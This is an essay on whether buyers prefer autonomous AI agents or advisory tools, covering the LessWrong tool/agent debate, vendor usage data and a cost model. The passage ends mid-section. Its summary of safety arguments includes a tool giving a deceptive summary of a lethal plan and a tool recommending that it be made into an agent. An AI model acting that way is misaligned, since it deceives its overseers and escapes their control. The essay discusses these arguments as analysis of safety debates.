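# Why markets favor autonomous AI agents over advisory tools, and what could change that

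## Advisory tools, autonomous agents and the claim about buyers

An advisory tool gives a person information or a recommendation and leaves every action to that person. An autonomous agent carries out actions toward a goal without a person approving each one. Developers can build a good deal of software either way. Since 2011, people who worry about the risks of advanced AI have argued over which kind developers should build and which kind customers will want. The usual view is that customers will want agents. Most of the people who made this claim about commerce were arguing about safety and discussed commerce in passing.

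A trip to the airport shows the difference between an advisory tool and an autonomous agent. A traveller can open a map application, which compares the possible routes and displays the best one. The traveller still drives, and can ignore the route or ask for one that avoids a certain road. Alternatively, the traveller can get into a self-driving car and name the airport. The car may well take the same route, but nobody has to steer it.

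In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a post on the web forum LessWrong, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described the difference between a tool and an agent as a single instruction. In the section on tools, which another member reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, both systems first use a data set to calculate which action would maximize some parameter. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool summarizes the calculation for a person, including what the action is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions also score well.

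A year earlier, in an exchange with Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Karnofsky had written the tool out as a few lines of code. The program predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores each outcome against what the user asked for, and ends with a command to report the best action. Changing "report" to "execute" would make the program an agent. Tallinn pressed this point, arguing that anyone could add a short "master" program that repeatedly queries the predictor for the next action and carries it out. He thought the addition "rather trivial". Karnofsky replied, "Probably though not definitely."

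If Tallinn was right, an advisory tool stays advisory because someone prefers it that way or a rule requires it, not because of any technical barrier to turning it into an agent.

### How much a person approves

Many designs fall between the map and the driverless car. A car might steer itself along the motorway but wait for a tap from the driver before changing lanes, or drive the whole way and ask only before taking a toll road. A delivery company might go further and send a vehicle out each morning with a standing instruction to clear the day's parcels, without naming a destination. Tallinn borrowed terms for these levels of autonomy from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An oracle answers questions, a genie fulfils a wish, as the car does when it takes its passenger to the airport, and a sovereign has an open-ended mandate to operate in the world.

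A system can also move along this scale after someone has bought it. Karnofsky expected as much. He suggested that people could let a tool skip particular steps of human review once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended. A system administrator who commented on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* described this as ordinary working practice: write a program that answers a question, and when it does so reliably, give it the power to act on as little human input as possible. (The administrator had learned to do this safely through "long experience and many errors", and still got surprises.)

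This shift can happen without any change to the software. A driver who follows a phone's directions without thinking has delegated the route, even though the map is still a tool by any definition. So it is sometimes more accurate to say that a system is used as a tool than that it is one.

Readers commenting on Stuart Armstrong's LessWrong post *Tools want to become agents* (2014) disagreed about which machines are agents because they were using the word in two senses. One reader called the driverless car an agent, while another denied that a robot vacuum cleaner or an air conditioner with a thermostat was one. In the first sense, an agent is something that has goals, and perhaps enough intelligence to surprise its owner. In the second, which is the definition given above, an agent is something that acts without a person approving each action. The air conditioner is an agent in this second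 sense, though a very limited one, because nobody has to approve each time its compressor switches on.

Non-agentic AI is designed to answer, predict or explain without pursuing goals through actions of its own. This definition concerns how a system works internally, and by it even the map is a doubtful case. In a footnote to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen writes that Google presumably runs constant experiments on Google Maps users and adjusts the service to increase traffic and advertising revenue. Customers can see who is driving but can't see much of how the service works, so the approval test is better for explaining what people buy.

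### Buyers, users and vendors

The buyer pays for a system and the user works with it. They are often the same person when the system is a private car, but usually different people in a hospital. Managers there may buy software that warns about dangerous drug combinations, and doctors who had no say in the purchase then see the warnings all day. The vendor, who builds and sells the system, has separate interests, since an agent might sell for more than a tool or might bring the vendor more lawsuits.

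Statements about what "the market" wants tend not to distinguish between these people. Gwern's claim that agents are what "we and the free market want" covers everybody, so it is hard to check against any particular fact. Sales figures are evidence about buyers, counts of how often doctors close warnings unread are evidence about users, and a company's launch of a new agent shows what one vendor hopes to sell. This evidence can conflict. A hospital can keep paying for warnings its doctors ignore, and a clerk can quietly let an agent do work for which the employer bought an advisory tool.

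In the study of advice, a decision aid is anything that supplies information or a recommendation to a person who has to decide, such as a dosing chart, a credit score or a route on a phone. Uptake is the share of occasions on which people use a decision aid that is available to them. A driver who opens the map on three trips out of ten has an uptake of 30%. An override occurs when a user dismisses a recommendation or warning that the system has shown, as when the driver goes straight on after the phone shows a turn. Low uptake and frequent overrides are different problems, since a person who never opens the map has not rejected its advice.

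Liability is legal responsibility for harm, and it largely determines who pays after an accident. If a driver follows a map and hits a cyclist, the driver is the obvious person to hold responsible. If the car drove itself, its owner, its manufacturer or the company that wrote the software may be responsible instead. Procurement is how an organization decides what to buy, from whom and on what terms. Public bodies in particular often have to follow written procurement rules, so they may not buy what their staff would have chosen.

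### Where the claim came from

In May 2011 Karnofsky was evaluating the work of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a small organization that wanted to ensure that a future highly intelligent machine would have goals compatible with human welfare. On a call with Tallinn, who thought well of the institute, he asked why such a machine would need to act at all. If a computer could predict what the world would look like after each possible action, its designers could have it report those predictions instead of acting on them. In the emails that followed, the two called this "Google Maps AGI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine that can match people at all kinds of intellectual work.

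On 15 May Karnofsky wrote that Google Maps does not drive anyone's car unless the owner manages to connect the two, "something that is neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". His claim that connecting them is not tempting is a prediction about customers, and the later argument about markets contradicts it.

Tallinn came close to that argument ten days later. He wrote that groups with competing systems would be under enormous pressure to make theirs the most powerful, and that one way to do so was to cut the time a system spends idle, for example while it waits for the next human interaction. This is an early reference to the time and attention a person spends reading, checking and carrying out advice. Karnofsky agreed that the pressure existed but thought it was irrelevant. In his view, the first reckless owner of such a system would probably win outright by asking it for superweapons,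 and would have little reason to let it act on its own.

By 24 June they were close to giving up on agreement. Tallinn summarized Karnofsky's position as at least 99% confidence that the first AGI would be this kind of tool, that it would have no harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to make another sort of AGI. Tallinn put the probability of all three at less than 10%, and probably less than 1%. Karnofsky said the summary was not exactly his view but was close enough for the moment. He added that they differed more over philosophy, and over intuitions about how people would use a given sort of AI, than over computer science. Tallinn did not think this explanation was worth pursuing. It looks right, at least about the part of the disagreement that concerns buyers, because neither man offered the other any evidence about what people do when they can choose between advice and delegation.

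The public version followed on 11 May 2012. (Gwern's essay dates it to 2013, but LessWrong's *Tool AI* page gives the earlier date.) Karnofsky now argued that people should picture AGI as a tool by default, because practically all existing software could run as one, and that an AGI in tool mode would be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent. People could inspect its reasoning and test a proposed goal before giving that goal to anything able to act. He also addressed the objection that humans would build agents anyway to outrun rival teams. He replied that a programmer who did this would be ignoring conventional wisdom out of "shortsighted greed", and that the remedy was security measures to stop people launching unsafe agents.

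That reply describes someone grabbing for power and leaves out the ordinary customer who would rather not drive. A commenter on Karnofsky's post brought up that customer's case, arguing that robot cars are clearly agents, since they take passengers where they ask to go, and that no answer to a question, however good, is useful in the same way.

The first formal replies were about safety and had little to do with customers. Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, answered within the week in *Tools versus agents*. He saw the danger in the instruction to summarize. If the tool ranks its plans by whether people in the future would agree that the summary was good, the top plan might be one that kills everyone, with a summary that promises to cure everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's best-known researcher, responded on 12 June in *Reply to Holden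 on 'Tool AI'* and classed the proposal as a kind of oracle that makes plans and does not modify itself. According to LessWrong's summary, he listed several ways such a tool would be about as hard to specify and make safe as an agent.

In his second contribution, of 4 July 2014, Armstrong considered someone asking a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources at hand. One of those resources is the AI itself, which is clever and may be able to improve itself. For almost any goal, then, the best plan will be some version of "turn me into an agent AI with that goal", and the smarter the AI, the better that plan becomes. One reader objected that a tool told to do some finite thing and stop would not set up an agent, because an agent would not stop. The reply in the thread was that telling a tool to suggest a plan and stop does not limit what the plan contains.

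The plan is still only advice until a person accepts it, and this argument doesn't explain why a person would. Another reader came closer to explaining this by asking how anyone could keep people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time".

Gwern's essay, dated 2016 in the *'AI safety' tag* index on Gwern's site, filled the gap with economics. Its commercial argument is that people want results and a human in the loop slows them down. It also makes the technical argument that systems able to act will become more intelligent than systems that only advise. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, has since argued for building tools instead. The commercial argument is now close to common knowledge. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says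 that AI laboratories are trying to make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it.

### What the claim says, and what depends on it

Gwern makes several claims of varying strength about why people will choose agents. One is that users prefer them. Another is that competition may force a firm to give up an advisory tool it likes, because rivals who delegate the same work are faster or cheaper. Gwern also observes that people differ, so some will inevitably use agents. This is almost certainly true and is enough to worry someone who fears a single dangerous agent, but a company can't use it to predict whether advice will sell.

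The claim also comes with conditions. Gwern expects people to prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse", and allows that regulation, or fear of rare disasters, may slow or even stop their adoption. These conditions are fair, but they make the claim hard to disprove, because a defender can explain any market in which advisory tools win by saying that the agent there must have been considerably worse. A proper test needs a task for which both exist, and a measure of how well each performs that does not come from sales figures. If the agent does the job about as well, at a similar price and within the law, and buyers still pay for advice, the claim is wrong about that task. If the agent performs badly or the law forbids it, advisory tools can keep selling without contradicting the claim.

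Safety researchers care about the answer because advice leaves the action with a person, who can decline a bad plan before anything happens. This protection is limited, since Armstrong's misleading summary would get past a trusting reader, and Karnofsky himself called his tool "an enormously dangerous entity" in the wrong hands because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted. But if the protection is worth having even some of the time, it matters whether customers will pay for advice. If they will, a developer can decline to build an agent and stay in business. Otherwise, the developer loses sales to competitors that build agents, and keeping a person in charge depends on law, on the terms under which institutions buy and pay, or on a design that makes advice much less trouble to use.

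## What buyers and users of AI choose today

Companies that connect an AI model to their own software mostly hand it whole tasks. People who type into a chat window are split about evenly between handing over a task and working through it with the model. Both findings come from the Economic Index, Anthropic's series of reports since early 2025 on how customers use its AI model, Claude. They support the claim that markets favor agents less strongly than they appear to, because of what Anthropic counts as automation.

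### Tasks handed over whole

For each report, Anthropic has Claude read a large sample of conversations and sort them into five types. Two count as automation. In a "directive" conversation, the user states a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. In a "feedback loop", the user mostly passes back results, such as error messages, until the task is done. In the other three types, which count as augmentation, the user refines a piece of work with Claude, asks Claude to check something, or asks for an explanation.

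Business customers usually reach Claude through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own programs send requests to the model without anyone typing. Anthropic first analyzed this traffic in September 2025 and found that 77% of business uses were automated, compared with about half of the conversations in its chat product.

| Data from | Chat, augmented | Chat, automated | Business API, automated |
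|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | – |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | about 75% |
| February 2026 | 53% | – | sharply lower |

(Anthropic gave the November chat shares along with the change since August, so the August chat figures carry some rounding.)

Chat users' shift away from collaboration partly reversed in late 2025. The directive share rose from 27% in January to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. When Anthropic (2026) reported the reversal in January 2026, it still thought the underlying trend was toward automation, but slower than the August figure had implied. It also suggested that new product features, such as persistent memory, might have made collaboration easier.

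In its next report, Anthropic (2026) found in the February data that collaboration in chat had edged up again and that automation in API traffic had "decreased sharply". The trade news site PPC Land attributed the API drop to a shift in how workflows are classified, which is plausible. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had come to make up a large share of API traffic, and it splits a job into many small requests that the classifier labels one at a time. A request from the middle of a fully delegated job could easily be labeled collaboration. The drop is therefore weak evidence that businesses had begun delegating less work to AI, and the 77% figure is less reliable than it first appeared.

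A bigger problem with using any of these figures to test the claim about agents is that "automated" here means that someone handed over a whole task, not that they let a machine act in the world. A person who asks for a cover letter and gets one in a single reply has had an automated conversation, but still has to read the letter and decide whether to send it, so by this report's definitions the exchange is closer to advice. A programmer who discusses every change with Claude Code is collaborating, but this is closer to agency because Claude Code edits the files.

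The high automated share among API customers also partly reflects what APIs are used for. A firm that wants an adviser for its staff buys a chat product, while one that wants ten thousand invoices sorted overnight uses the API. The share is evidence that many businesses have tasks like sorting invoices, but it is little evidence of what they would choose for work that either an adviser or an automated system could support.

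The June 2026 report comes closer to answering that by comparing people who produced the same kind of output with different products. Anthropic rated, from 1 to 5, how much Claude decided on its own. The rating was higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork (Anthropic's assistant for office work, which the report pools with chat) for 26 of 31 kinds of output. The difference is clearest for blog posts and articles. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced one took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt.

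The overall gap was only 0.37 points on the five-point scale. About two thirds of it came from people delegating more of the same task, and the rest came from a different mix of tasks. Claude Code users also tend to run stronger models, but a gap of 0.26 points remained when Anthropic compared only conversations on its mid-range model, Sonnet. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. If so, some of the apparent preference for delegation is a response to the interface. But people who already want to delegate may also pick the product that makes it easy, and usage data can't separate the two explanations.

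All of this comes from one vendor, which sells agents and uses its own model to do the sorting. Its customers also do far more programming than the average office worker.

### How much freedom users give an agent

Claude Code provides something close to a natural experiment on whether users want to approve an AI's actions. By default, it asks the user before each action, but users can turn this off. The setting lets them switch from "report" to "execute", the change that Karnofsky and Tallinn argued about in 2011.

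Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The system administrator on LessWrong described the same habit.

But interruptions also rose with experience. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between one human prompt and the next), and experienced users interrupted about 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners have little reason to interrupt because they approve each step beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This seems right, because approving every step takes attention even when nothing is wrong, and watching takes less if the agent is usually right.

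More than half of sessions still involved some manual approval, even among the most experienced users. These users had kept using the product for hundreds of sessions and had every chance to switch approval off. People who disliked working with an agent had presumably left by then, so if anything this group should lean toward autonomy.

The autonomous turns were also mostly brief, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest turns, one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between the autumn of 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat as new users arrived. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that habit and limited trust held users back more than the models' ability did. Anthropic calls the gap between what models can handle and what users let them do a "deployment overhang". The term implies that users are too cautious, but they could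 just as easily have learned what a mistake can lead to.

Anthropic examined nearly a million actions, such as running a piece of code or sending a message, by agents that other companies had built on Claude. It could see only single actions. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and nearly half were in software engineering. Human involvement was less common on complex jobs (67% of actions) than on the simplest ones (87%), perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical when a job has hundreds of them. These figures are Claude's own estimates, and a company might have a person check the results later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

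People also keep some decisions and delegate others. In the roughly 400,000 Claude Code sessions covered by Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), users made about 70% of planning decisions (what to do and what counts as finished) but only 20% of execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, with about twelve for users whom a classifier rated as experts in the subject and about five for novices.

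In the February 2026 data from the chat product, however, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were more likely to iterate with Claude and much less likely to hand over a task in a single instruction. Anthropic had guessed a year before that experienced users would automate more, and said that this evidence counted against the guess. This finding and the previous one are compatible if experience teaches people which jobs to delegate. A coding agent can check its work by running tests, but a chat model drafting an investment memo has no such test, so the person who knows what the memo is for has to keep reading and correcting it.

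### Asking and doing in ChatGPT

OpenAI, whose chatbot ChatGPT has the largest audience, sorts messages differently. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) defines "asking" as seeking information or clarification, "doing" as wanting ChatGPT to produce an output or perform a task, and "expressing" as wanting neither. In the company's first large study, *How people are using ChatGPT* (September 2025), nearly half of messages were asking and 40% were doing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*. OpenAI interpreted this to mean that people value ChatGPT most as an advisor.

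Eleven months later, OpenAI was stressing the opposite. Its *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as outside it. Asking was still the largest category outside work, where most use of personal accounts takes place.

The topics people bring to ChatGPT have shifted toward advice. In data OpenAI released in October, which cover a million messages a month from personal accounts, writing fell from 34.1% of requests in July 2024 to 21.4% in September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). Practical guidance, which includes how-to advice, tutoring and health questions, rose from 26.1% to 28.1% and has been the largest category since March 2025. Help with programming, mathematics and data analysis fell from 13.5% to 4.6%. Even at work, Americans with personal accounts use ChatGPT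 most for help with decisions, which makes up 21.6% of their work requests (Rijo, 2026, *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*). Requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% of their work use in a year.

This evidence is limited because OpenAI's figures exclude business accounts and Codex, its agent for coding and office work. If a programmer who used to paste code into ChatGPT now gives the whole job to Codex, that work no longer appears in the figures, and advice makes up a larger share of the remaining messages even though nobody has asked for more of it. The work-related share of messages fell from 51.6% to 32.2% over the same period, as one would expect if some work had moved elsewhere or if many people had joined who use ChatGPT for things like recipes and holidays. The data do establish that demand for advice is very large and has survived the arrival of agents.

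"Doing" has the same flaw as Anthropic's "automated". Most "Doing" requests produce text or pictures that a person then uses, so asking for a polite email to a landlord counts as "Doing" even if the user never sends it.

### Agents inside companies

Use of AI agents is growing quickly from a small base. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper on Codex, found that the number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth among people who are not software developers. By June, Codex had more than 5 million weekly users, about a fifth of them knowledge workers outside software development, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026).

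*The Shift to Agentic AI* reports that, among customers, fewer than 1% of individual users and 17.3% of users in organizations used Codex at least once in the 28 days to 11 June 2026, while nearly everyone inside OpenAI did.

According to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, Codex produced 64% of the combined output of Codex and ChatGPT among business customers in June 2026, measured in tokens (the word fragments in which a model produces text). An agent working through a long job generates far more text than a chatbot answering a question, as OpenAI acknowledged in *From assistance to execution* (2026), so a minority of users can account for most of the tokens. The token share is therefore a fair guide to where computing power goes but a poor guide to how many people prefer an agent. The same is true of the growth rates OpenAI gives for particular departments since February, such as 108-fold in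 legal work, where use started from almost nothing, and fivefold in engineering.

Buyers also vary widely in how much they use AI. The top tenth of OpenAI's business customers produced 8.3 times as many tokens per active user as typical ones in June, up from 2.6 times in January. OpenAI takes this as a sign that many organizations still use simple chat assistants. Both groups can buy the same models, so access doesn't explain why the typical firm still uses chat.

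Earlier surveys of companies show a similar pattern. In the consulting firm McKinsey's 2025 annual AI survey, 23% of respondents said their organizations were scaling up an AI agent somewhere in the business, and another 39% said theirs were experimenting with one. In any single business function, such as marketing or finance, no more than 10% said they were scaling one. A project that a manager describes as "scaling" may also involve an agent that people still supervise.

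Revenue is harder to divide, because the same subscription often pays for both a chatbot and an agent. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was earning about $13 billion a year, about 70% of it from consumers paying for ChatGPT. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was earning about $14 billion a year, including more than $2.5 billion from Claude Code, whose revenue had more than doubled since the start of the year. On those figures, chat subscriptions earned several times as much as the best-known coding agent, but the agent was growing much faster. The comparison is rough, because the figures come from different companies and are old for this industry.

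At the firms that have delegated most to AI agents, reviewing all of the agents' work takes too much time. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would have taken half the working week. Employees stopped reviewing everything and built tools to monitor the agents. Most other firms delegate far less. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces around AI, which is slower and more expensive than buying a subscription.

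### Two medical machines that sold badly

Sedasys, a Johnson & Johnson machine that sedated patients during colonoscopies and similar examinations, is a well-known example of an autonomous product that failed commercially. It gave the sedative propofol, monitored the patient's breathing and blood oxygen, and reduced or stopped the dose by itself if the patient was becoming too deeply sedated. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in May 2013. Press reports put the cost at about $150 per procedure, compared with about $2,000 for an anesthesiologist. In March 2016, after weak sales, Johnson & Johnson announced that it would stop selling the machine.

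Several things help explain why Sedasys failed despite the price difference. Anesthesiologists had campaigned against it, and its approval let hospitals use it only on healthy adults, only for lighter sedation than many American doctors and patients were used to, and only with an anesthesia professional immediately available. So a hospital that bought the machine still needed the person it was supposed to replace. Insurers often paid the $2,000 on a separate bill, and in those cases the hospital did not get the saving either.

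Autonomous retinal screening has faced fewer obstacles but has still spread slowly. Diabetes can damage the retina without symptoms, and American guidelines recommend regular eye examinations, which many patients miss. In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, a system that examines photographs of the retina taken in an ordinary clinic and reports whether the patient should see an eye specialist, without a doctor reading the images. In its main trial of 900 patients, it caught about 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of those without it. American doctors have had a billing code for such tests since 2021, and the maker has accepted liability for the system's errors.

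In a 2023 NEJM AI study of medical AI use, Kevin Wu and colleagues found 15,097 claims for AI screening for diabetic eye disease in a large database of American insurance claims up to June 2023. About 38 million Americans have diabetes. The database doesn't include every patient, and use has probably grown since, but no plausible correction would show rapid adoption. The software saves an expert a few minutes of reading the photographs, but a clinic that wants the test still has to buy a camera, train someone to use it, find time to take the photographs during a visit, and arrange a specialist appointment for anyone who fails.

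### A medical adviser that spread quickly

Doctors have adopted an AI product that only answers questions and leaves the rest of the work to them. OpenEvidence, an American company, runs a service that gives short answers to doctors' clinical questions, with references to the medical literature. In July 2025 the company said that more than 40% of US physicians used the service daily and that it was handling 8.5 million consultations a month, up from about 358,000 a month a year earlier. Investors valued the company at $3.5 billion that month and at $12 billion in January 2026.

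The usage figures are the company's own, and logins don't measure whether doctors followed the answers. But even half the claimed usage would be remarkable, because doctors have long ignored advice from hospital software. Part of the difference is that doctors choose to sign up for OpenEvidence themselves, and it is free because advertisers pay for it. The advice also comes when a doctor asks for it, and the alternative is searching through papers or a reference work. Reading the reply takes less time than that search, so the advice reduces the doctor's total work, whereas an unrequested warning adds to it.

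OpenEvidence shows that an advisory product can grow very fast. It is less clear that buyers turned down an agent, because American law, with few exceptions, allows only licensed people to prescribe and order tests, so these doctors had hardly any agents to choose from. Doctors also use OpenEvidence for free, and the buyers are advertisers, so its growth shows what users like when they do not pay.

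### Customer service goes back to people, partly

In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, two thirds of the total, and was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much emphasis on cost, that quality had suffered, and that it was hiring people again so that customers could always reach a human. Klarna kept the assistant, which went on handling most of the conversations, although news coverage treated the change as a retreat from AI.

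In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The bank workers' union replied that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and answering phones themselves. In August, the bank apologized, said the jobs had not been redundant, and let the staff stay.

Both companies had judged the agent by how it handled the average call. An assistant that can tell most customers where their refund is may still fail badly with a customer whose account someone has emptied, and that is the customer who leaves or complains to a newspaper. The buyer and the user also want different things here. Klarna saved money, while the customer with the difficult problem suffered from the failure and had no say in the purchase.

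### Why delegation won in some places and failed in others

In most of these failures, the autonomous machine competed with a human expert rather than an advisory tool. A gastroenterologist who asks an anesthesiologist to sedate a patient is still delegating work, as is a family doctor who sends a patient to an eye specialist or a bank customer who asks a clerk to fix a mistake. Sedasys and Klarna show that people may choose to delegate to a person instead of a machine, which limits the market for agents but doesn't increase sales of advisory tools.

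Sedasys is not a fair test of the claim either, since regulators allowed it to do only part of the job. Retinal screening is harder to reconcile with the claim, because the machine was accurate, legal and eligible for payment, yet clinics still hesitated to use it. The most likely reason is that reading the image was never the expensive part. An agent saves its buyer money only if it takes over the most time-consuming step or the whole series of steps around it.

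Software offers the cleanest comparison between advisory tools and autonomous agents, because a developer can have the same model suggest a line of code or carry out the whole task, under the same law and often on the same subscription. OpenAI reports that over the past two years developers have moved from asking for suggestions to delegating whole tasks. It explains that a codebase gives the agent most of the context it needs, and tests make the result easy to check. A programmer can also usually undo a bad change, whereas a doctor cannot undo an overdose. These reasons have little to do with a general taste for autonomy. OpenAI says other office work has moved more slowly because the tasks are harder to specify and there is often no clear way to tell whether the result is right.

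When a mistake is easy to find and reverse, people give up little by approving the finished work instead of each step. Otherwise, someone has to check before the agent acts, which removes much of the agent's time advantage. The doctors using OpenEvidence, for example, have to understand the case well enough to sign the prescription, no matter who or what proposed it.

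## When delegating a task is worth more than advice about it

A buyer choosing between an advisory tool and an agent compares two sets of costs. With advice, the buyer still pays someone to do the job, including the extra time that person spends reading the advice, and bears the cost of any remaining mistakes. With an agent, the buyer pays for some supervision and bears the cost of the agent's mistakes. Excluding the price of the software, the cost of one case is as follows.

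Cost with advice = labor + uptake × review cost + error cost × (human error rate − uptake × error reduction)

Cost with an agent = supervision + error cost × agent error rate

The error reduction is the number of percentage points by which the advice lowers the error rate when the person uses it. Uptake appears twice because an adviser that nobody consults takes up no time and prevents no mistakes. (This is slightly generous to the tool, since closing an unwanted warning also takes a few seconds.)

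Suppose an insurance company pays a clerk $20 for the time it takes to settle a claim, and the clerk gets 6% of claims wrong. Reading an advisory tool's advice takes $1 worth of time and cuts the error rate to 3% when the clerk uses it. An agent can settle the claim with $2 worth of supervision and gets 5% of claims wrong. These numbers are invented, and advice may not halve errors in practice. The table includes an uptake rate of 34%, from research on how often clinicians use decision aids.

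| | An error costs $300 | An error costs $3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk alone | $38 | $200 |
| Clerk with advice, 34% uptake | $35.28 | $169.74 |
| Clerk with advice, always used | $30 | $111 |
| Agent | $17 | $152 |

When an error costs $300, the agent is cheaper than the adviser no matter how often the clerk follows the advice. Even a perfect adviser that the clerk always followed would cost more, because the clerk's time and the reading would still come to $21.

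When an error costs $3,000, the cheaper option depends on how often the clerk uses the advice. Always using it rather than never using it saves $90 in errors and adds $1 in reading time, a net saving of $89. The agent is $48 cheaper than the clerk alone, so advice is cheaper than the agent if the clerk uses it in more than 48/89 of cases, or about 54%.

If clerks always use the advisory tool, advice becomes cheaper than the agent when an error costs more than $950. That threshold rises to about $91,700 if they use it only 34% of the time, because they then get 4.98% of claims wrong, almost exactly as many as the agent, and the buyer pays an extra $18 per claim for practically no gain in accuracy.

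In this example, the clerk who always uses the tool is the most accurate option, but a sensible buyer will still choose the agent when mistakes are cheap. An insurer that can tell which claims would be expensive to get wrong might buy both, sending cracked windscreens to the agent and serious injuries to a clerk who uses the tool.

### What would change the result

Liability law can make an error more expensive when an agent commits it than when a clerk does. If a clerk's mistake costs the insurer $300, the agent's mistake would have to cost more than $560 before advice became cheaper, even with full uptake. The law could also favor the agent. If the agent's vendor accepts liability, as the maker of the retinal screening system did, the insurer's cost per claim falls to $2 plus whatever the vendor adds to the price.

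Payment rules affect the choice between delegation and advice mainly by changing the buyer's labor cost. If an outside payer reimburses human time but not software, the buyer pays less for labor. In the $300 case, the payer would have to cover more than $13 of the clerk's $20 to change the buyer's choice.

A rule that a person must make the final decision either removes the agent from the market or raises the cost of supervising it. That cost would have to rise from $2 to more than $15 before the agent was worth less than advice that the clerk always used. A quick signature won't cost that much, so such a rule protects advisory tools only if the person has to do something close to the original job.

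Better design can raise uptake and reduce reading time. That could decide the $3,000 case, where uptake only has to rise from 34% to 55%. In the $300 case, the tool would have to cut the cost of the clerk's labor to less than $7, perhaps by filling in the forms and drafting the letter to the customer. A tool that did all that would be close to an agent that needs a person's approval before it acts.

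Better AI can favor either option, since it can improve both the advice and the agent. But if the agent's error rate fell to 3%, it would be as accurate as the clerk with the adviser and cost $19 less per claim, however expensive errors were. Advice is therefore the better choice only if the clerk and the tool together stay more accurate than the agent by enough to cover the cost of the clerk.

### Gwern's argument from the slowest step

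Gwern's economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, to explain what happens to the human part of a job as software improves. Under this law, the steps that stay slow limit how much a process gains when another step speeds up. If a step takes 10% of the total time, making it instantaneous shortens the process by only 10%.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives the example of high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell shares within fractions of a second. If a person overseeing the program accounts for half of the delay in each decision, better software can never make the program more than twice as fast. As the software improves, the person accounts for a larger share of the remaining delay, and the firm gains more by removing them. Gwern adds that a firm may accept an AI that is inferior in many other ways if it is much faster or cheaper. The insurer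 whose errors cost $300 each does this when it chooses an agent that makes more mistakes than a well-advised clerk.

This argument is strongest where a late answer is worthless. Gwern points out that nobody wants excellent advice on which stock to buy for a few microseconds. The insurer's calculation includes the cost of the clerk's time but not the cost of delay, which is about right for many jobs. Customers may like having a claim settled in a minute instead of an afternoon, but they will rarely pay much more for it. Amdahl's law therefore explains trading better than it explains, say, the choice of a cancer treatment, where a doctor's twenty minutes are a small part of a months-long process.

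Removing people can also make each mistake more expensive. In August 2012, faulty trading software at the American firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Gwern finds this unsurprising, because a trading firm can't keep many people in the loop and stay profitable, and the few it keeps may not find the problem before the losses mount. So a buyer who saves on supervision can't assume that each error will cost the same as before. An agent can also repeat one mistake across thousands of cases overnight, which an average cost per case hides.

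Amdahl's law also limits agents, as the slow spread of retinal screening suggests. When people still do the steps around the agent, their speed limits how quickly the whole task gets done, so the firm will be tempted to delegate the next step too.

### Who reviews the code?

Programming is a good place to look for both effects because AI has made one step, writing code, much faster. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) each engineer got accepted per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early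 2025.

It is uncertain how much of this increase came from AI. By comparing developers' output before and after they adopted the tools, and adjusting for changes that affected everyone, He and colleagues estimate a gain of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase reached all developers at once and may or may not have been due to AI.

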